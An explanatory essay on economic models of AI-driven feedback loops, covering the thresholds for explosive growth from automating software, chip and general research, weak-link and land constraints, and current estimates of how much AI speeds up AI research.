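Research on chips has had exceptionally high returns. The β of 0.2 that Bloom and colleagues found for transistors corresponds to an r of 5 when λ is 1. *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, an article from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, gives the raw figures. From 1971 to 2011, investment in semiconductors rose 18-fold while the computing power of a chip rose about a million-fold. That is 4.2 doublings of investment and 20 doublings of computing power, so r is about 4.8. The article describes this as a fivefold gain for each doubling of investment, but an r of 5 means that computing power doubles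 five times, a 32-fold gain.

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill start from a similar figure of about 5 for computing power per dollar. That figure covers every input to chip research, so if thinking makes up 60 per cent of the total, r for thinking alone is about 3. They double this to 6 because better chips also let a company train a more capable model. They then reduce it to perhaps 4 because engineers find the easy improvements first, and lower it again because some experts believe current chip technology is close to its physical limits. They still expect r to be comfortably above 1. The doubling is the most debatable step because the gain depends on training runs continuing to grow.

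Better software works on every chip a company already owns, but a better chip design helps only once the company has bought the new chips. Better designs currently spread quickly because companies are buying chips so fast. The world's AI computing capacity is growing 3.3-fold a year, so chips less than a year old supply about 70 per cent of it. If capacity grew by 20 per cent a year and few chips wore out, chips less than a year old would supply only about a sixth, and better designs would spread much more slowly.

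### More chips

AI can close the chip production loop by itself only if robots do the physical work, including building more robots. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill argue that this loop has at least constant returns, because twice as many robots can build twice as many robots. If AI also improves the robots, doubling the inputs more than doubles the output. Constant returns alone would produce rapid growth without acceleration. 80,000 Hours cites an Epoch AI calculation in which general-purpose robots that cost less than $10,000 each raise economic growth to 30 per cent a year. Trammell and Korinek conclude that fully automating production would speed up growth even if people still did all the research, but that the effect of automating research alone is ambiguous.

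Each cycle of this loop takes at least as long as building a complete set of chip factories, power plants and robot factories. Nobody knows how short that time could become. Existing industry might provide a head start, since the car factories that now make about 90 million cars a year could perhaps make 100 million to a billion robots a year instead.

The economic feedback loop doesn't need robots, because companies can use their revenue to pay people to build more factories. If a chip that costs $2 an hour to run did the work of an office worker, it could earn $20 an hour or more, and its owner would want to buy many more chips. 80,000 Hours adds that the computing power of the leading AI companies grows three- to fourfold a year while their revenue grows four- to fivefold, and treats this as evidence that doubling computing power more than doubles revenue. But those companies' software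 also improved over the same period. If software efficiency tripled each year, effective compute grew about tenfold a year, much faster than revenue. Each extra chip should also earn less as AI labour becomes plentiful, and 80,000 Hours expects that, without robots, those earnings would eventually fall below the cost of the chip.

### How automation makes labour accumulable

*Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?* (Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek, 2025), a set of slides, begins with an economy that has no AI, where machines accumulate but people do not. Capital has an exponent of 0.4 in production and 0.1 in research, and β is 3.4. The dominant eigenvalue, which must exceed 1 for growth to accelerate, is about 0.44, only slightly more than the 0.4 that machines contribute by themselves. Growth therefore continues only as long as the population keeps growing.

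Labour has an exponent of 0.6 in production. If AI takes over 20 per cent of workers' tasks, AI labour has an exponent of 0.12 and human labour keeps 0.48. The number of people responds to progress no more than before, but AI labour is the product of software and computing power, which both grow with progress. The combined exponent of the accumulable inputs therefore rises from 0.40 to 0.52. If AI took over every task, this exponent would reach 1, and output could grow in proportion to machines and AI without population growth.

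Automation therefore moves tasks across the boundary, from human labour, which progress can't increase, to an input that it can, while the workers themselves stay outside. Epoch AI writes, from an investor's point of view, that once digital workers can replace human labour, spending can increase every key input. Tasks can move in the same way in research, where the gain is larger if ideas are easier to find than in the economy as a whole.

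### The explosion condition

The full model has four activities, which are producing goods and services, software research, chip research and the general research that raises productivity elsewhere. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues find that growth explodes if

fY + fS × rS + fH × rH + fA × rA/(1 − α) > 1

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| fY | Share of tasks that AI does in producing goods and services | Varies |
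| fS | Share of tasks that AI does in software research | Varies |
| fH | Share of tasks that AI does in chip (hardware) research | Varies |
| fA | Share of tasks that AI does in general research | Varies |
| rS | Returns to software research | 1 |
| rH | Returns to chip research | 5 |
| rA | Returns to general research | 0.32 |
| α | Capital's share of income, so 1 − α is labour's share | 0.4 |

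The condition comes from working out how much extra AI labour a 1 per cent increase in AI labour eventually produces. Suppose AI does 10 per cent of the tasks in all four activities. One per cent more AI labour then has the same effect on software research as 0.1 per cent more researchers, and software becomes 0.1 per cent better because rS is 1. In chip research, where r is 5, the same extra effort increases the computing power a dollar buys by 0.5 per cent.

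AI labour also raises output by 0.06 per cent directly, and the machines that this extra output pays for bring the total to 0.1 per cent. General research improves technology by 0.032 per cent, which raises output by 0.05 per cent once more machines are in place. Dividing by 1 − α accounts for the added machines. Together, these effects raise both output and spending on chips by about 0.15 per cent.

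AI labour grows with software, computing power per dollar and spending on chips, so the original 1 per cent produces another 0.1 + 0.5 + 0.15 = 0.75 per cent. The next rounds add 0.57 per cent and 0.43 per cent, and the total, including the original 1 per cent, comes to about 4 per cent. If the three terms added up to more than 1 per cent, each round would be larger than the last and the total would have no limit.

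| What AI does | Software | Chips | Goods and services | General research | Sum | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All software research, nothing else | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | Exactly at the threshold |
| All software research, 5% elsewhere | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 1.33 | Singularity in about 6 years |
| 80% of software research, 5% elsewhere | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 1.13 | Singularity in about 16 years |
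| 10% of everything | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.75 | No explosion |

When the returns to software (rS) are exactly 1, software grows exponentially without speeding up. Adding a small amount of automation elsewhere makes the economy's growth explosive, and chip research accounts for three quarters of that effect. Automation elsewhere also makes the outcome less sensitive to rS. With 5 per cent automation elsewhere, growth becomes explosive at an rS of only 0.67, a value near the bottom of the ranges that Ho and Whitfill estimated for two of their three subfields. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues use "singularity" to mean the date when the equations reach infinity.

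If AI automates the same share of every activity, the threshold is 13 per cent. It is 17 per cent if automation is limited to software and chip research, and 20 per cent if it is limited to chip research. Automating different shares of each activity can also be enough, such as half of software research and slightly more than a tenth of chip research.

Below the threshold, automation can still raise growth a great deal. In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column about the paper, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues report that automating 8 per cent of tasks doubles the economy's long-run growth rate. They also report that automating a task in chip research has ten times the effect of automating one in goods production, but the condition gives a ratio of five. Ten is about right for comparing chip research with general research, where the weight is 0.32/0.6, or 0.53. Korinek did the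 research at the University of Virginia but has since joined Anthropic, one of the companies whose progress the model describes.

### How far can the thresholds be trusted?

Most of the 13 per cent result comes from the number for chips, because chip research supplies two thirds of the sum when AI does an equal share of everything. The r of 5 for chips comes from decades in which human engineers shrank transistors, while the number of engineers grew 18-fold. In an explosion, research labour could grow by many orders of magnitude, and chips would be much nearer to their physical limits. The r of 5 is also higher than Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill's figure of 3 for thinking alone. The table gives the results for lower values.

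| Returns to chip research | Threshold if AI does the same share of everything | Sum if AI does all software research and 5% elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 13% | 1.33 |
| 3 | 18% | 1.23 |
| 1 | 28% | 1.13 |
| 0 | 39% | 1.08 |

When r is 1, the threshold doubles to 28 per cent. The sum in the right-hand column always exceeds 1, but only because software research alone already reaches the threshold. If rS were 0.8, the sum would fall below 1 whenever r for chips was 1 or less.

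In the model, software research uses only labour, human or AI, and no experiment compute. Davidson and colleagues list compute and data bottlenecks among the things their 2025 version does not address. If software research instead combined AI labour with experiment compute, with σ at 1 and compute's share at two thirds (the share Ho and Whitfill estimated), the six-year explosion would disappear. With rS at 1, a 1 per cent increase in the stock of compute would raise software by two thirds of that plus one third of the growth in AI labour, or 1.5 per cent. AI labour, the product of software and compute, would then grow by 2.5 per cent. In the other activities, where AI does 5 per cent of the work, each 1 per cent of growth in AI labour leads to 0.33 per cent more compute. The initial 1 per cent increase in compute would therefore lead to a further increase of only 0.82 per cent.

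An explosion is still possible in this version if compute's share is below about 49 per cent, or if better software lets the same chips support more experiments. With a share of two thirds, a 1 per cent improvement in software would have to be equivalent to about 0.27 per cent more experiment compute, which is within the plausible range. Experiment compute is a smaller obstacle than within the software-only boundary because the stock of chips can now grow, but it is still large enough to reverse the headline result.

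The 2025 version also assumes, unrealistically, that fixed shares of output go into machines and chips whatever those investments earn. Investors would spend far more if chips earned ten times their cost, so the model may understate how strongly the economy would respond. But part of the recent growth in computing capacity comes from spending a growing share of output on chips, which can't continue for long. A share that starts at 1 per cent reaches 32 per cent after five doublings and 64 per cent after six.

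The model also leaves out the time it takes to build factories and the extra cost of building them quickly. If a chip factory takes three years to build, a six-year path to a singularity has room for two successive generations of factories. These delays matter most near the end of the path, when output in the model has to multiply within months or weeks, and less at the beginning, when most of the growth comes from software.

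A sum above 1 also doesn't mean that fast growth will arrive soon. If an economy grows by 3 per cent a year and its growth rate rises by 0.1 per cent for every 1 per cent of extra output, growth is explosive, but the growth rate takes about 170 years to double. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge in their column that an economy just past the threshold could take many decades to reach the singularity. The sum is 1.13 whether AI does 15 per cent of everything or 80 per cent of software research and 5 per cent of the rest, but fast growth could arrive at different times in the two cases, because software efficiency already triples every year while the wider economy grows by a few per cent.

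The history of farming raises another doubt, because machines took over far more than 13 per cent of human work on farms alone and growth didn't explode. In their slides, Davidson and colleagues discuss this example, in which tractors led to more food, more people and then better tractors. They reply that farming may have put the economy on course for an explosion, that diminishing returns are milder in software and chips, and that they do not model every bottleneck. The last reply is a major concession, because the condition assumes that the tasks left to people never hold back the rest.

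### Forethought's odds

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, writing for Forethought, estimate how likely each loop is to sustain accelerating progress by itself once AI has taken over the work. They count progress as accelerating when each jump in capability, such as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3, takes less time than the previous one. They leave out regulation and other human choices that might slow progress, so the overall chances are lower than these estimates. They call their work a rough research note.

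| Loop | Their view of r | Chance that it is enough alone | Chance when combined with the loops above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Around 1, possibly slightly higher | 50% | – |
| Chip technology | Comfortably above 1 | 65% | 75% |
| Chip production | Robustly above 1 | 80% | 90% |

Software gets even odds because its r is so close to the threshold. Chip technology gets higher odds because of its long record of progress, and chip production gets the highest because robots that build robots need no new ideas to keep growth going. The loops are combined by adding their values of r, as in the explosion condition when AI performs all the research.

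The estimate of r for chips is about 4 before the allowance for physical limits, so a 35 per cent chance that the true figure is too low for acceleration implies very wide margins of error. The combined chances are also lower than they would be if the loops were independent. If they were, there would be an 82.5 per cent chance that software or chip technology was sufficient by itself, before counting the cases where only the two together are strong enough. Forethought puts the combined chance at 75 per cent. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill explain that the loops share some risks. Extra compute might not make AI much more intelligent, which would weaken both chip loops, or extra intelligence might not help much with research, which would weaken all three.

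These probabilities are informed guesses, and the ranking of the loops is more reliable than the percentages. The loops more likely to accelerate also take longer to respond. Software is the least certain to accelerate but responds within weeks, while robots and factories have the strongest case for acceleration and the longest delays.

### A model with delays and ceilings

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) models the world economy and AI development together, including several things that the explosion condition leaves out. Investment in chips, software research and chip research produces effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms. Effective compute automates tasks and raises output, and part of that output is reinvested in AI. Anyone can change the model's assumptions in an online simulator.

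| | Explosion condition | *GATE* |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks AI can do | The modeller chooses it | Rises with effective compute |
| Investment | Fixed shares of output | A planner chooses it to maximise the value of consumption over time |
| Cost of expanding quickly | None | Rises faster than the amount of compute added |
| Better chip designs | Raise the computing power that money buys | Raise the computing power that money buys |
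| Limits on efficiency | None | Ceilings on both chips and software |
| Productivity research outside AI | Included | Left out |

Whether the share of automated tasks is fixed makes a large difference. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues' condition takes it as given, so an economy in which AI does 10 per cent of everything stays at a sum of 0.75. In *GATE*, more chips increase both the number of AI workers and the range of tasks they can do. A company can extend its AI's abilities by training a larger model or by using more compute on each task. If the trade-off is two to one, a hundredfold increase in the compute used on a task extends those abilities as far as a tenfold larger training run. This puts the share of automated tasks inside the boundary, so an economy below the threshold can cross it as its stock of chips grows.

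*GATE* also treats research input as accumulable before any automation. Its equations for software and chip efficiency have the form of Jones's equation, with spending in place of researchers, so higher output can pay for faster research whether people or machines do the work. This conveniently combines researchers, experiments and equipment in one number, but it assumes that money can always buy more research. If the number of skilled people is nearly fixed, part of any budget increase only raises their pay.

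Other constraints slow growth. An advanced chip costs about $30,000 in *GATE*'s calculations, but a worldwide expansion would cost more per chip because suppliers of factories and equipment raise their prices when everyone wants to expand at once. Chips also wear out or become obsolete quickly, and the heat from computing limits how much computing the planet can support. *GATE*'s users can add a factor of production that never accumulates, such as land. With ceilings on efficiency, growth can accelerate for a time, but technology can't become infinite.

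80,000 Hours describes two views about advanced AI. On the slower view, for which its example is *GATE*, chips and robots matter more than software, and growth accelerates gradually over 5 to 20 years. On the faster view, represented by AI 2027, software drives an intelligence explosion lasting 3 to 12 months, and the chip and robot loops take over later.

Some of *GATE*'s assumptions bias its growth estimates upward and others bias them downward. Its planner looks after everyone's consumption and knows the future, so would probably invest more in AI than real companies do, although optional settings can make the planner uncertain or short-sighted. *GATE* also leaves out data shortages, as do Davidson, Halperin and colleagues. It leaves out all technological progress unrelated to AI, which lowers growth in every scenario.

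## Can the tasks and resources that stay fixed stop an explosion?

Even the widest boundary leaves out some tasks and resources. Some work may be possible only for people, the supply of land is fixed, and physics limits chip efficiency. Any of these could end an explosion, but they matter at different times. Tasks that people still do can slow growth from the beginning, because they absorb a large part of the economy's spending. A distant limit, such as a few tasks that AI can never learn, hardly affects the early acceleration and mainly determines how far it goes.

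### Weak links

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, modeled AI as the latest form of automation, with machines gradually taking over tasks from people. If the tasks are complements, the slowest one limits total output. A car factory with unlimited engines but only 40 wheels a day can finish only ten cars a day. As machines make some tasks cheaper, spending shifts to the tasks that hardly improve, which economists call Baumol's cost disease. Growth can therefore stay ordinary even when machines do nearly every task, but in the model it can explode if machines take over every task in both production and research.

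Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, call the limiting tasks weak links. If machines became infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share s of spending, and nothing else changed, output would rise by a factor of (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ)), where σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. The table shows this factor for software, about 2 per cent of American GDP, and for all work that people could do remotely on a computer, which Jones and Tonetti take to be a third of GDP.

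| σ | Output after infinite automation of software | Output after infinite automation of all thinking work |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.01 times | 1.19 times |
| 0.5 | 1.02 times | 1.5 times |
| 0.75 | 1.06 times | 3.4 times |
| 0.9 | 1.2 times | 38 times |
| 1 | No limit | No limit |

The formula understates the gain because it leaves the displaced workers idle. If everyone who used to do thinking work moved to the remaining jobs and doubled the labour there, output at a σ of 0.3 would rise by nearly 50 per cent instead of 19. But the table shows that σ affects the gain far more than this correction does.

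Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.3, the mean estimate for capital and labour in a review of many studies that they cite. More recent estimates run from 0.4 to 0.7. All these estimates are upper limits for σ between tasks, because they include firms' ability to move a task from people to machines. Jones and Tonetti also point out that a chip now has 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet the share of income that goes to information technology has fallen from about 4.3 per cent around 2000 to 3.0 per cent. That share should have risen if computers could easily replace other inputs. This is good evidence about ordinary computers, which could do only some of the tasks in an office, but weaker evidence about AI that can do most of them.

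### What past automation implies

In Jones and Tonetti's model, a firm can use either machines or people for any task, and it switches to machines once they become as cheap as people. Because the two cost the same at that moment, the switch itself adds nothing to productivity. The gain comes afterwards, because machines improve faster than people do.

To measure this gain, they combined official American data on output, capital and pay with an estimate, which they call "heroic", of the share of tasks that machines do. To make the estimate, they asked ChatGPT's Deep Research, a tool that searches and summarises the literature, to list the essential tasks in each sector and judge how far firms had automated each one in each decade. They also assumed that the tasks firms automate next have high labour costs on average.

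Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines did 33 per cent of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 81 per cent in 2023. Machines took over about 1.7 per cent of the remaining human tasks each year, and their productivity grew at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people's. They also estimate that if firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, while machines kept improving at the tasks they already did, at least 87 per cent of the productivity growth up to 2023 would have disappeared.

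The result depends heavily on ChatGPT's answers. If automation was really half as fast as those answers imply, the minimum lead of machines over people falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. Jones and Tonetti describe the paper as preliminary and plan to repeat the exercise many times to check its consistency.

Their figures help explain why growth didn't explode when machines took over most farm work. Machines did a third of the tasks in 1950 and earned 35 per cent of income. By 2023 they did four fifths of the tasks but earned only 42 per cent of income. In the explosion condition, where σ is 1, the share of tasks that AI does is also the percentage by which effective labour rises when AI labour rises by 1 per cent. When tasks are complements, the share of tasks automated can be much larger than that percentage.

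### How long weak links delay acceleration

To project growth, Jones and Tonetti assume that output funds research, as in the economic feedback loop. Better ideas make machines more productive, so firms automate more tasks, output rises and research speeds up. They set λ at 1 and β at 3 and compare a future in which machines keep improving at their historical pace with one in which machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry.

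| | Past pace continues | Every machine improves as in computing |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' yearly lead over people | 3.6 points | 9.5 points |
| Human tasks automated each year, at the start | 1.7% | 4% |
| Growth at the start | 2.0% a year | 4.2% a year |
| Later growth | 2.5% a year by 2075 | Above 6% by 2030, nearly 10% by 2040 |
| Combined strength of the loops | 0.95 | 2.06 |

The last row corresponds to the sum in the explosion condition, so growth explodes if the value there exceeds 1. In the computer future, income becomes infinite shortly before 2060. Jones and Tonetti stress that this is slow, because even loops twice as strong as an explosion requires need about 40 years to automate the weak links away. If the past pace continues, income per person in 2060 is only 13 per cent above its old trend. Growth in that future would eventually settle at about 19 per cent a year, but getting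 there would take far longer than a century.

The combined strength is roughly (0.5 + x/(1 − σ))/3, where x is the percentage of human tasks that firms automate each year, 0.5 is the yearly percentage improvement in people's own productivity, and 3 is the economy's growth rate in per cent. Raising σ from 0.3 to 0.5 lifts the strength in the first future from about 1 to 1.3, which is enough for an explosion. Halving x instead lowers it to about 0.6. We therefore can't tell from the evidence on which side of the threshold ordinary automation lies. The finding that growth would accelerate slowly is more robust, because growth that starts at 2 per cent a year takes a long time to build up even at a strength of 1.3.

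This model also has a single automation process for the whole economy, including research, so it cannot represent a world in which AI takes over the work of AI companies years before it takes over plumbing. That scenario most worries people who expect a software explosion.

Jones and Tonetti also compared three long-run outcomes. In one, machines eventually do every task. In another, people keep about 3 per cent of tasks for ever. Their examples of work that people may keep for several decades include running a kindergarten class and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. In the third, the human share shrinks towards zero without reaching it. If the past pace continues, the three paths are indistinguishable for the next 75 years. A small set of permanently human tasks does not prevent the acceleration, but it eventually brings growth down to the rate at which people improve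 at those tasks. The acceleration starts slowly because people still do many tasks today and σ is low.

### The race between AI labour and automation

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, who derived the 13 per cent threshold, reply to the weak-link argument by considering how much effective labour, the combined work of people and AI, grows when AI labour grows by 1 per cent. This elasticity falls as more AI labour is applied to a fixed set of tasks. It can stay constant if AI keeps taking over new tasks, because the extra AI labour is then spread over more tasks and people concentrate on fewer.

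Suppose AI does 15 per cent of the tasks in every activity, slightly more than the threshold. AI and people start with the same amount of labour per task, and σ is 0.5. The table shows what happens as AI labour grows relative to human labour.

| AI labour relative to human labour | Elasticity if AI's share of tasks stays at 15% | Share of tasks AI must do to keep the elasticity at 15% |
|---|---|---|
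| Starting level | 15% | 15% |
| 10 times as high | 1.7% | 36% |
| 100 times as high | 0.2% | 64% |
| 1,000 times as high | 0.02% | 85% |

Without further automation, a tenfold increase in AI labour cuts the sum in the explosion condition from 1.13 to 0.13. With enough automation, the sum stays at 1.13 and the explosion continues. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues state the general requirement that the share of tasks left to people must shrink at least (1 − σ) times as fast as the ratio of AI to human labour grows. If σ is 0.5 and that ratio grows 10 per cent a year, people's share must shrink by at least 5 per cent a year. In the example, a slower pace is enough at first, but the full requirement applies once AI does most of the work.

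Automation would have to run at many times its historical pace to keep up with AI labour. Jones and Tonetti estimate that past automation ran at 1.7 per cent a year, which at a σ of 0.5 could keep up with AI labour that grew by 3.4 per cent a year. But software and computing capacity each grow about threefold a year, so AI labour grows roughly tenfold. To keep up, people's share of tasks would have to fall by 68 per cent a year, or by 21 per cent if σ were 0.9.

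The progress that lets a company run more AI researchers also lets each of them do more kinds of work, as in *GATE*, whereas a better tractor doesn't automate other farm work. Automation in AI research could therefore go much faster than it did in farming, so that comparison doesn't settle the race. How much faster depends on the tasks that are hardest for AI, and Cunningham and colleagues suggest that research taste may be one of them. If AI lacks taste, extra inference compute adds less and less to what a fixed number of human researchers can do.

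Davidson, Halperin and colleagues concede that tasks AI can never do eventually end the explosion, because people's share of tasks can't fall below that floor while AI labour keeps growing. The timing depends on σ. If 5 per cent of tasks always need people, AI does the rest and σ is 0.5, the elasticity falls below 13 per cent once there is about 2,400 times as much AI labour as human labour. At today's growth rates, AI labour would reach that ratio three to four years after equalling human labour. If σ is 0.9, the ratio has to reach about 10^20, and some other limit would almost certainly stop the explosion first.

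### Growth spurts

A fixed part of the software can end an acceleration in the same way as a fixed human task. In the growth spurts that Cunningham and colleagues describe, AI can improve only one of two necessary processes. Because the computing costs of the two add up, overall efficiency S follows

1/S = 1/S1 + 1/S2

Here AI improves only the second process. As S2 rises, each further 1 per cent increase raises S by less, which weakens the loop in two ways. The AI gains less capability from each improvement, so it finds fewer new ones, and those it does find add less to overall efficiency.

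Suppose the second process starts with 90 per cent of the compute, β is 0.4, and a 1 per cent improvement in overall software speeds up AI's discoveries in the second process by 1 per cent.

| Efficiency of the process AI improves | Overall efficiency | Growth rate of overall efficiency, relative to the start |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 3.1 | 1.36 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 1.10 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 0.13 |

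Progress accelerates until the second process is about four times as efficient, and then it slows. Overall efficiency can never rise more than tenfold. A company that measured its progress only in the first stage would see growth speed up by a third and might reasonably think an explosion had begun.

The second process could also have a low ceiling. If a piece of code already runs at half of the chip's maximum speed, research can at most double its speed. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking an idea takes few resources, such as making a finished model run faster, and least where it takes many, such as designing new architectures. They recommend recording which kinds of algorithm AI improves, because a total for all software would hide the difference.

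### Low apples and high apples

Tom Cunningham and a colleague at METR turned the same worry into a model of research itself. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare improving an algorithm to picking a tree. People can reach every apple, but they are slow and expensive. An AI agent is fast and cheap, but it reaches only the share h of the apples that hang low enough. The share left on the tree is

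apples left = h × e^(−a − p) + (1 − h) × e^(−p)

Here a is the agents' search effort and p is the people's, each equal to spending multiplied by the rate at which they find apples.

Suppose the agents can reach 60 per cent of the apples and search five times as efficiently as people. After one unit of spending, agents alone leave 62 per cent of the apples and people alone leave 82 per cent. After five units, the agents leave 40 per cent and the people 37 per cent. After ten units, the agents still leave 40 per cent, while the people leave 14 per cent. So each new agent makes quick progress and then stalls, and running a second copy adds almost nothing. It is best to spend on agents first and on people afterwards.

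Jones's equation can't reproduce this pattern because it represents software by a single number, S. Two companies could have equally efficient software even if one had used up the easy improvements and the other the hard ones. In the apple-picking model, the first company gains little from buying agents and the second gains a lot.

Cunningham and Shetty cite a public competition to train a model to GPT-2's level as fast as possible. Between May 2024 and the spring of 2026, the record fell from 45 minutes to 1.4. Muon, an optimiser developed by human researchers, cut training time by 21 per cent. Two improvements from AI systems cut it by about 1.2 and 0.9 per cent by replacing slow code and combining two operations. This comparison somewhat overstates the human advantage, because Muon came early, when large improvements were easier to find. Cunningham and Shetty are also unsure how far the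 agents of March 2026 could reach, putting it at about a week of professional labour in one passage and about a month in another.

In the model of self-improvement, the agent grows taller as the total number of picked apples rises. Each generation of AI picks every apple within its reach, which makes the next generation taller. Let b be the extra height from each extra apple and f(h) the density of apples at the agent's current height. Progress without human help sustains itself only if b × f(h) is above 1. If b is 1.2 and the density is 1, each generation's gain in height is 1.2 times the last. If the density drops to 0.7 higher up, each gain is only 0.84 times the last, and all the later gains add up to about five times the first.

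Cunningham and Shetty acknowledge that the dynamic version is only a proof of concept. It leaves out experiment compute, and human discoveries help the agents only by making the next generation of agents taller. In practice, a discovery such as a new architecture can also add low apples to the tree, because it creates many small things to tune. People who pick the high apples would keep supplying the agents with low ones, but progress would still depend on how fast the people worked.

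### Land, energy and physical limits

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues find that natural inputs barely change the conditions for an explosion, even though they seem to be the clearest example of a fixed factor. Giving a fixed natural factor an exponent of 10 per cent in goods production raises the share of tasks that AI must automate for an explosion from 13 to 14 per cent. The effect is small because most of the feedback comes from software and chip research, and in the model neither uses land.

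Erdil and Besiroglu reach a similar view for the whole economy, leaving chips and software aside. With returns to research of 0.32, growth accelerates as long as the accumulable inputs have a combined exponent above 0.68. If AI could do all human work, fixed factors could have an exponent of almost a third without preventing the acceleration. They also argue that those who expect fixed factors and physical limits to stop growth soon have not shown convincingly how much acceleration the limits would allow.

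Both calculations assume a σ of 1, which keeps land's weight the same however scarce it becomes. If land is hard to replace, its weight rises as other inputs grow, as with human tasks. The table uses a fixed factor with a starting weight of 10 per cent and applies Erdil and Besiroglu's threshold of 0.68. The output gains come only from growth in the other inputs, with technology held constant.

| σ between the fixed factor and other inputs | Growth in other inputs when acceleration ends | Gain in output by then | Largest possible gain |
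|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.9 times | 1.6 times | 2.7 times |
| 0.5 | 4.2 times | 3.2 times | 10 times |
| 0.75 | 76 times | 33 times | 1,000 times |
| 0.9 | About 440,000 times | About 35,000 times | 1 billion times |
| 1 | Never ends | No limit | No limit |

At a σ of 0.3, land practically prevents the explosion. At 0.9, land caps the economy only after it has grown tens of thousands of times larger. Nobody has a good estimate of σ for a future economy run by AI, but the value for land is probably not at the bottom of the table's range, because people have many ways to use less land. Energy is harder to judge. Companies can build more power stations, so a shortage lasting a few years would mostly cause a delay, but Cunningham and colleagues list power, capital and the growth of the wider economy among the things that could constrain compute.

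Limits on efficiency work differently from a scarce input. Until technology gets close to a maximum chip speed, or to a minimum amount of compute for training a model, the limit only makes the remaining improvements harder to find. Such a limit rules out the infinite output in the equations, but a very large acceleration could still come first. Its size depends on how far today's technology is from the limit, which may be much closer for chips than for software.

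Growth can also stay very fast after it stops accelerating. Erdil and Besiroglu call growth explosive if world output rises at least 30 per cent above its previous peak in a single year, whether or not the rate keeps rising. They calculate that an economy with no new ideas could sustain that pace if it saved a fifth of its output and an AI system that did one worker's job cost about $15,000 to build. Delays of a few years in building these systems would lower the rate only slightly. They put the odds of widespread automation followed by such growth this century at about even. Land, energy and capital are among the inputs they name that could be hard to expand quickly enough.

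## How strong is the feedback loop in current measurements?

Land, physics and tasks that only people can do matter less if the feedback loop is too weak to start an explosion. According to the most direct published estimate, from September 2026, the loop inside today's AI companies has a little over half the strength it would need to keep accelerating by itself. In November 2026, outside reviewers found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, probably mostly because of AI. Both findings can be true, because moving more chips to AI researchers speeds up progress for a while even when the loop is too weak to sustain an acceleration.

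### A threshold of 15 per cent

Cunningham and colleagues regroup the loops of the graph method into a product of three numbers, and progress accelerates if the product exceeds 1. One of the three numbers is r, which they estimate at 1. The other two are the response of AI capability to better software and the response of research effort to more capable AI.

Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. Across past models, each doubling of training compute is associated with a rise of about 4.5 points (6.5 points per unit of natural log). They assume that doubling software efficiency adds the same 4.5 points, because software and compute multiply each other. Gundlach's experiments suggest that software progress depends on ever larger training runs, in which case this assumption fails. Cunningham and colleagues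 still regard the 6.5 as the best-measured of their numbers.

If a company's software becomes twice as efficient and r is 1, the next doubling comes as quickly only if research effort has doubled too. The better software raises the index by 4.5 points, so those points must double research effort, which takes about 15 per cent per point (1 divided by 6.5). If each point raises research effort by more than that, progress accelerates without any growth in outside inputs. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so with outside inputs fixed, switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15 per cent more productive to keep progress at the same pace.

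Cunningham and colleagues have almost no direct evidence on how much each point raises productivity, so they estimate it from recent history. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies had not established that AI sped up engineers. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's staff have since reported a fourfold gain in productivity from using Claude. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point, which makes the product of the three numbers just under 0.6. For the product to reach 1, the staff would have needed a roughly tenfold gain over the same 16 points.

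The threshold falls as r rises, from about 19 per cent when r is 0.8 to about 10 per cent when r is 1.5. A gain of 9 per cent per point would be enough if r were above 1.7, and the fastest published estimate of software progress, tenfold a year, implies an r of 2.1. The conclusion that the loop is still too weak therefore depends on which estimate of software progress is right. In their note for METR, two of the economists describe the calibration as very loose and as a first draft.

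### Are researchers really four times as productive?

The fourfold figure comes from a March 2026 poll described in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The company asked 130 employees on its research teams how much more they produced with Claude Mythos Preview than they would have without any AI, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat lower, because many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question and because METR has found that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them. METR (2026) also considered an earlier Anthropic staff survey weak evidence because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions.

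The calculation also pairs a productivity gain from Mythos Preview with the index score of Opus 4.8. If Mythos Preview scores higher than Opus 4.8 on the index, each point corresponds to a productivity gain of less than 9 per cent.

A larger problem is that research also needs experiment compute, which doesn't become more plentiful when researchers work faster. Cunningham and colleagues note that research output should therefore respond less than people's own productivity does. Ho and Whitfill put compute at about two thirds of research spending. If labour has the remaining third and σ is 1, a fourfold gain in labour raises research effort about 1.6-fold. Spread over 16 points, that is 3 per cent per point, which gives the loop only about a fifth of the strength it needs.

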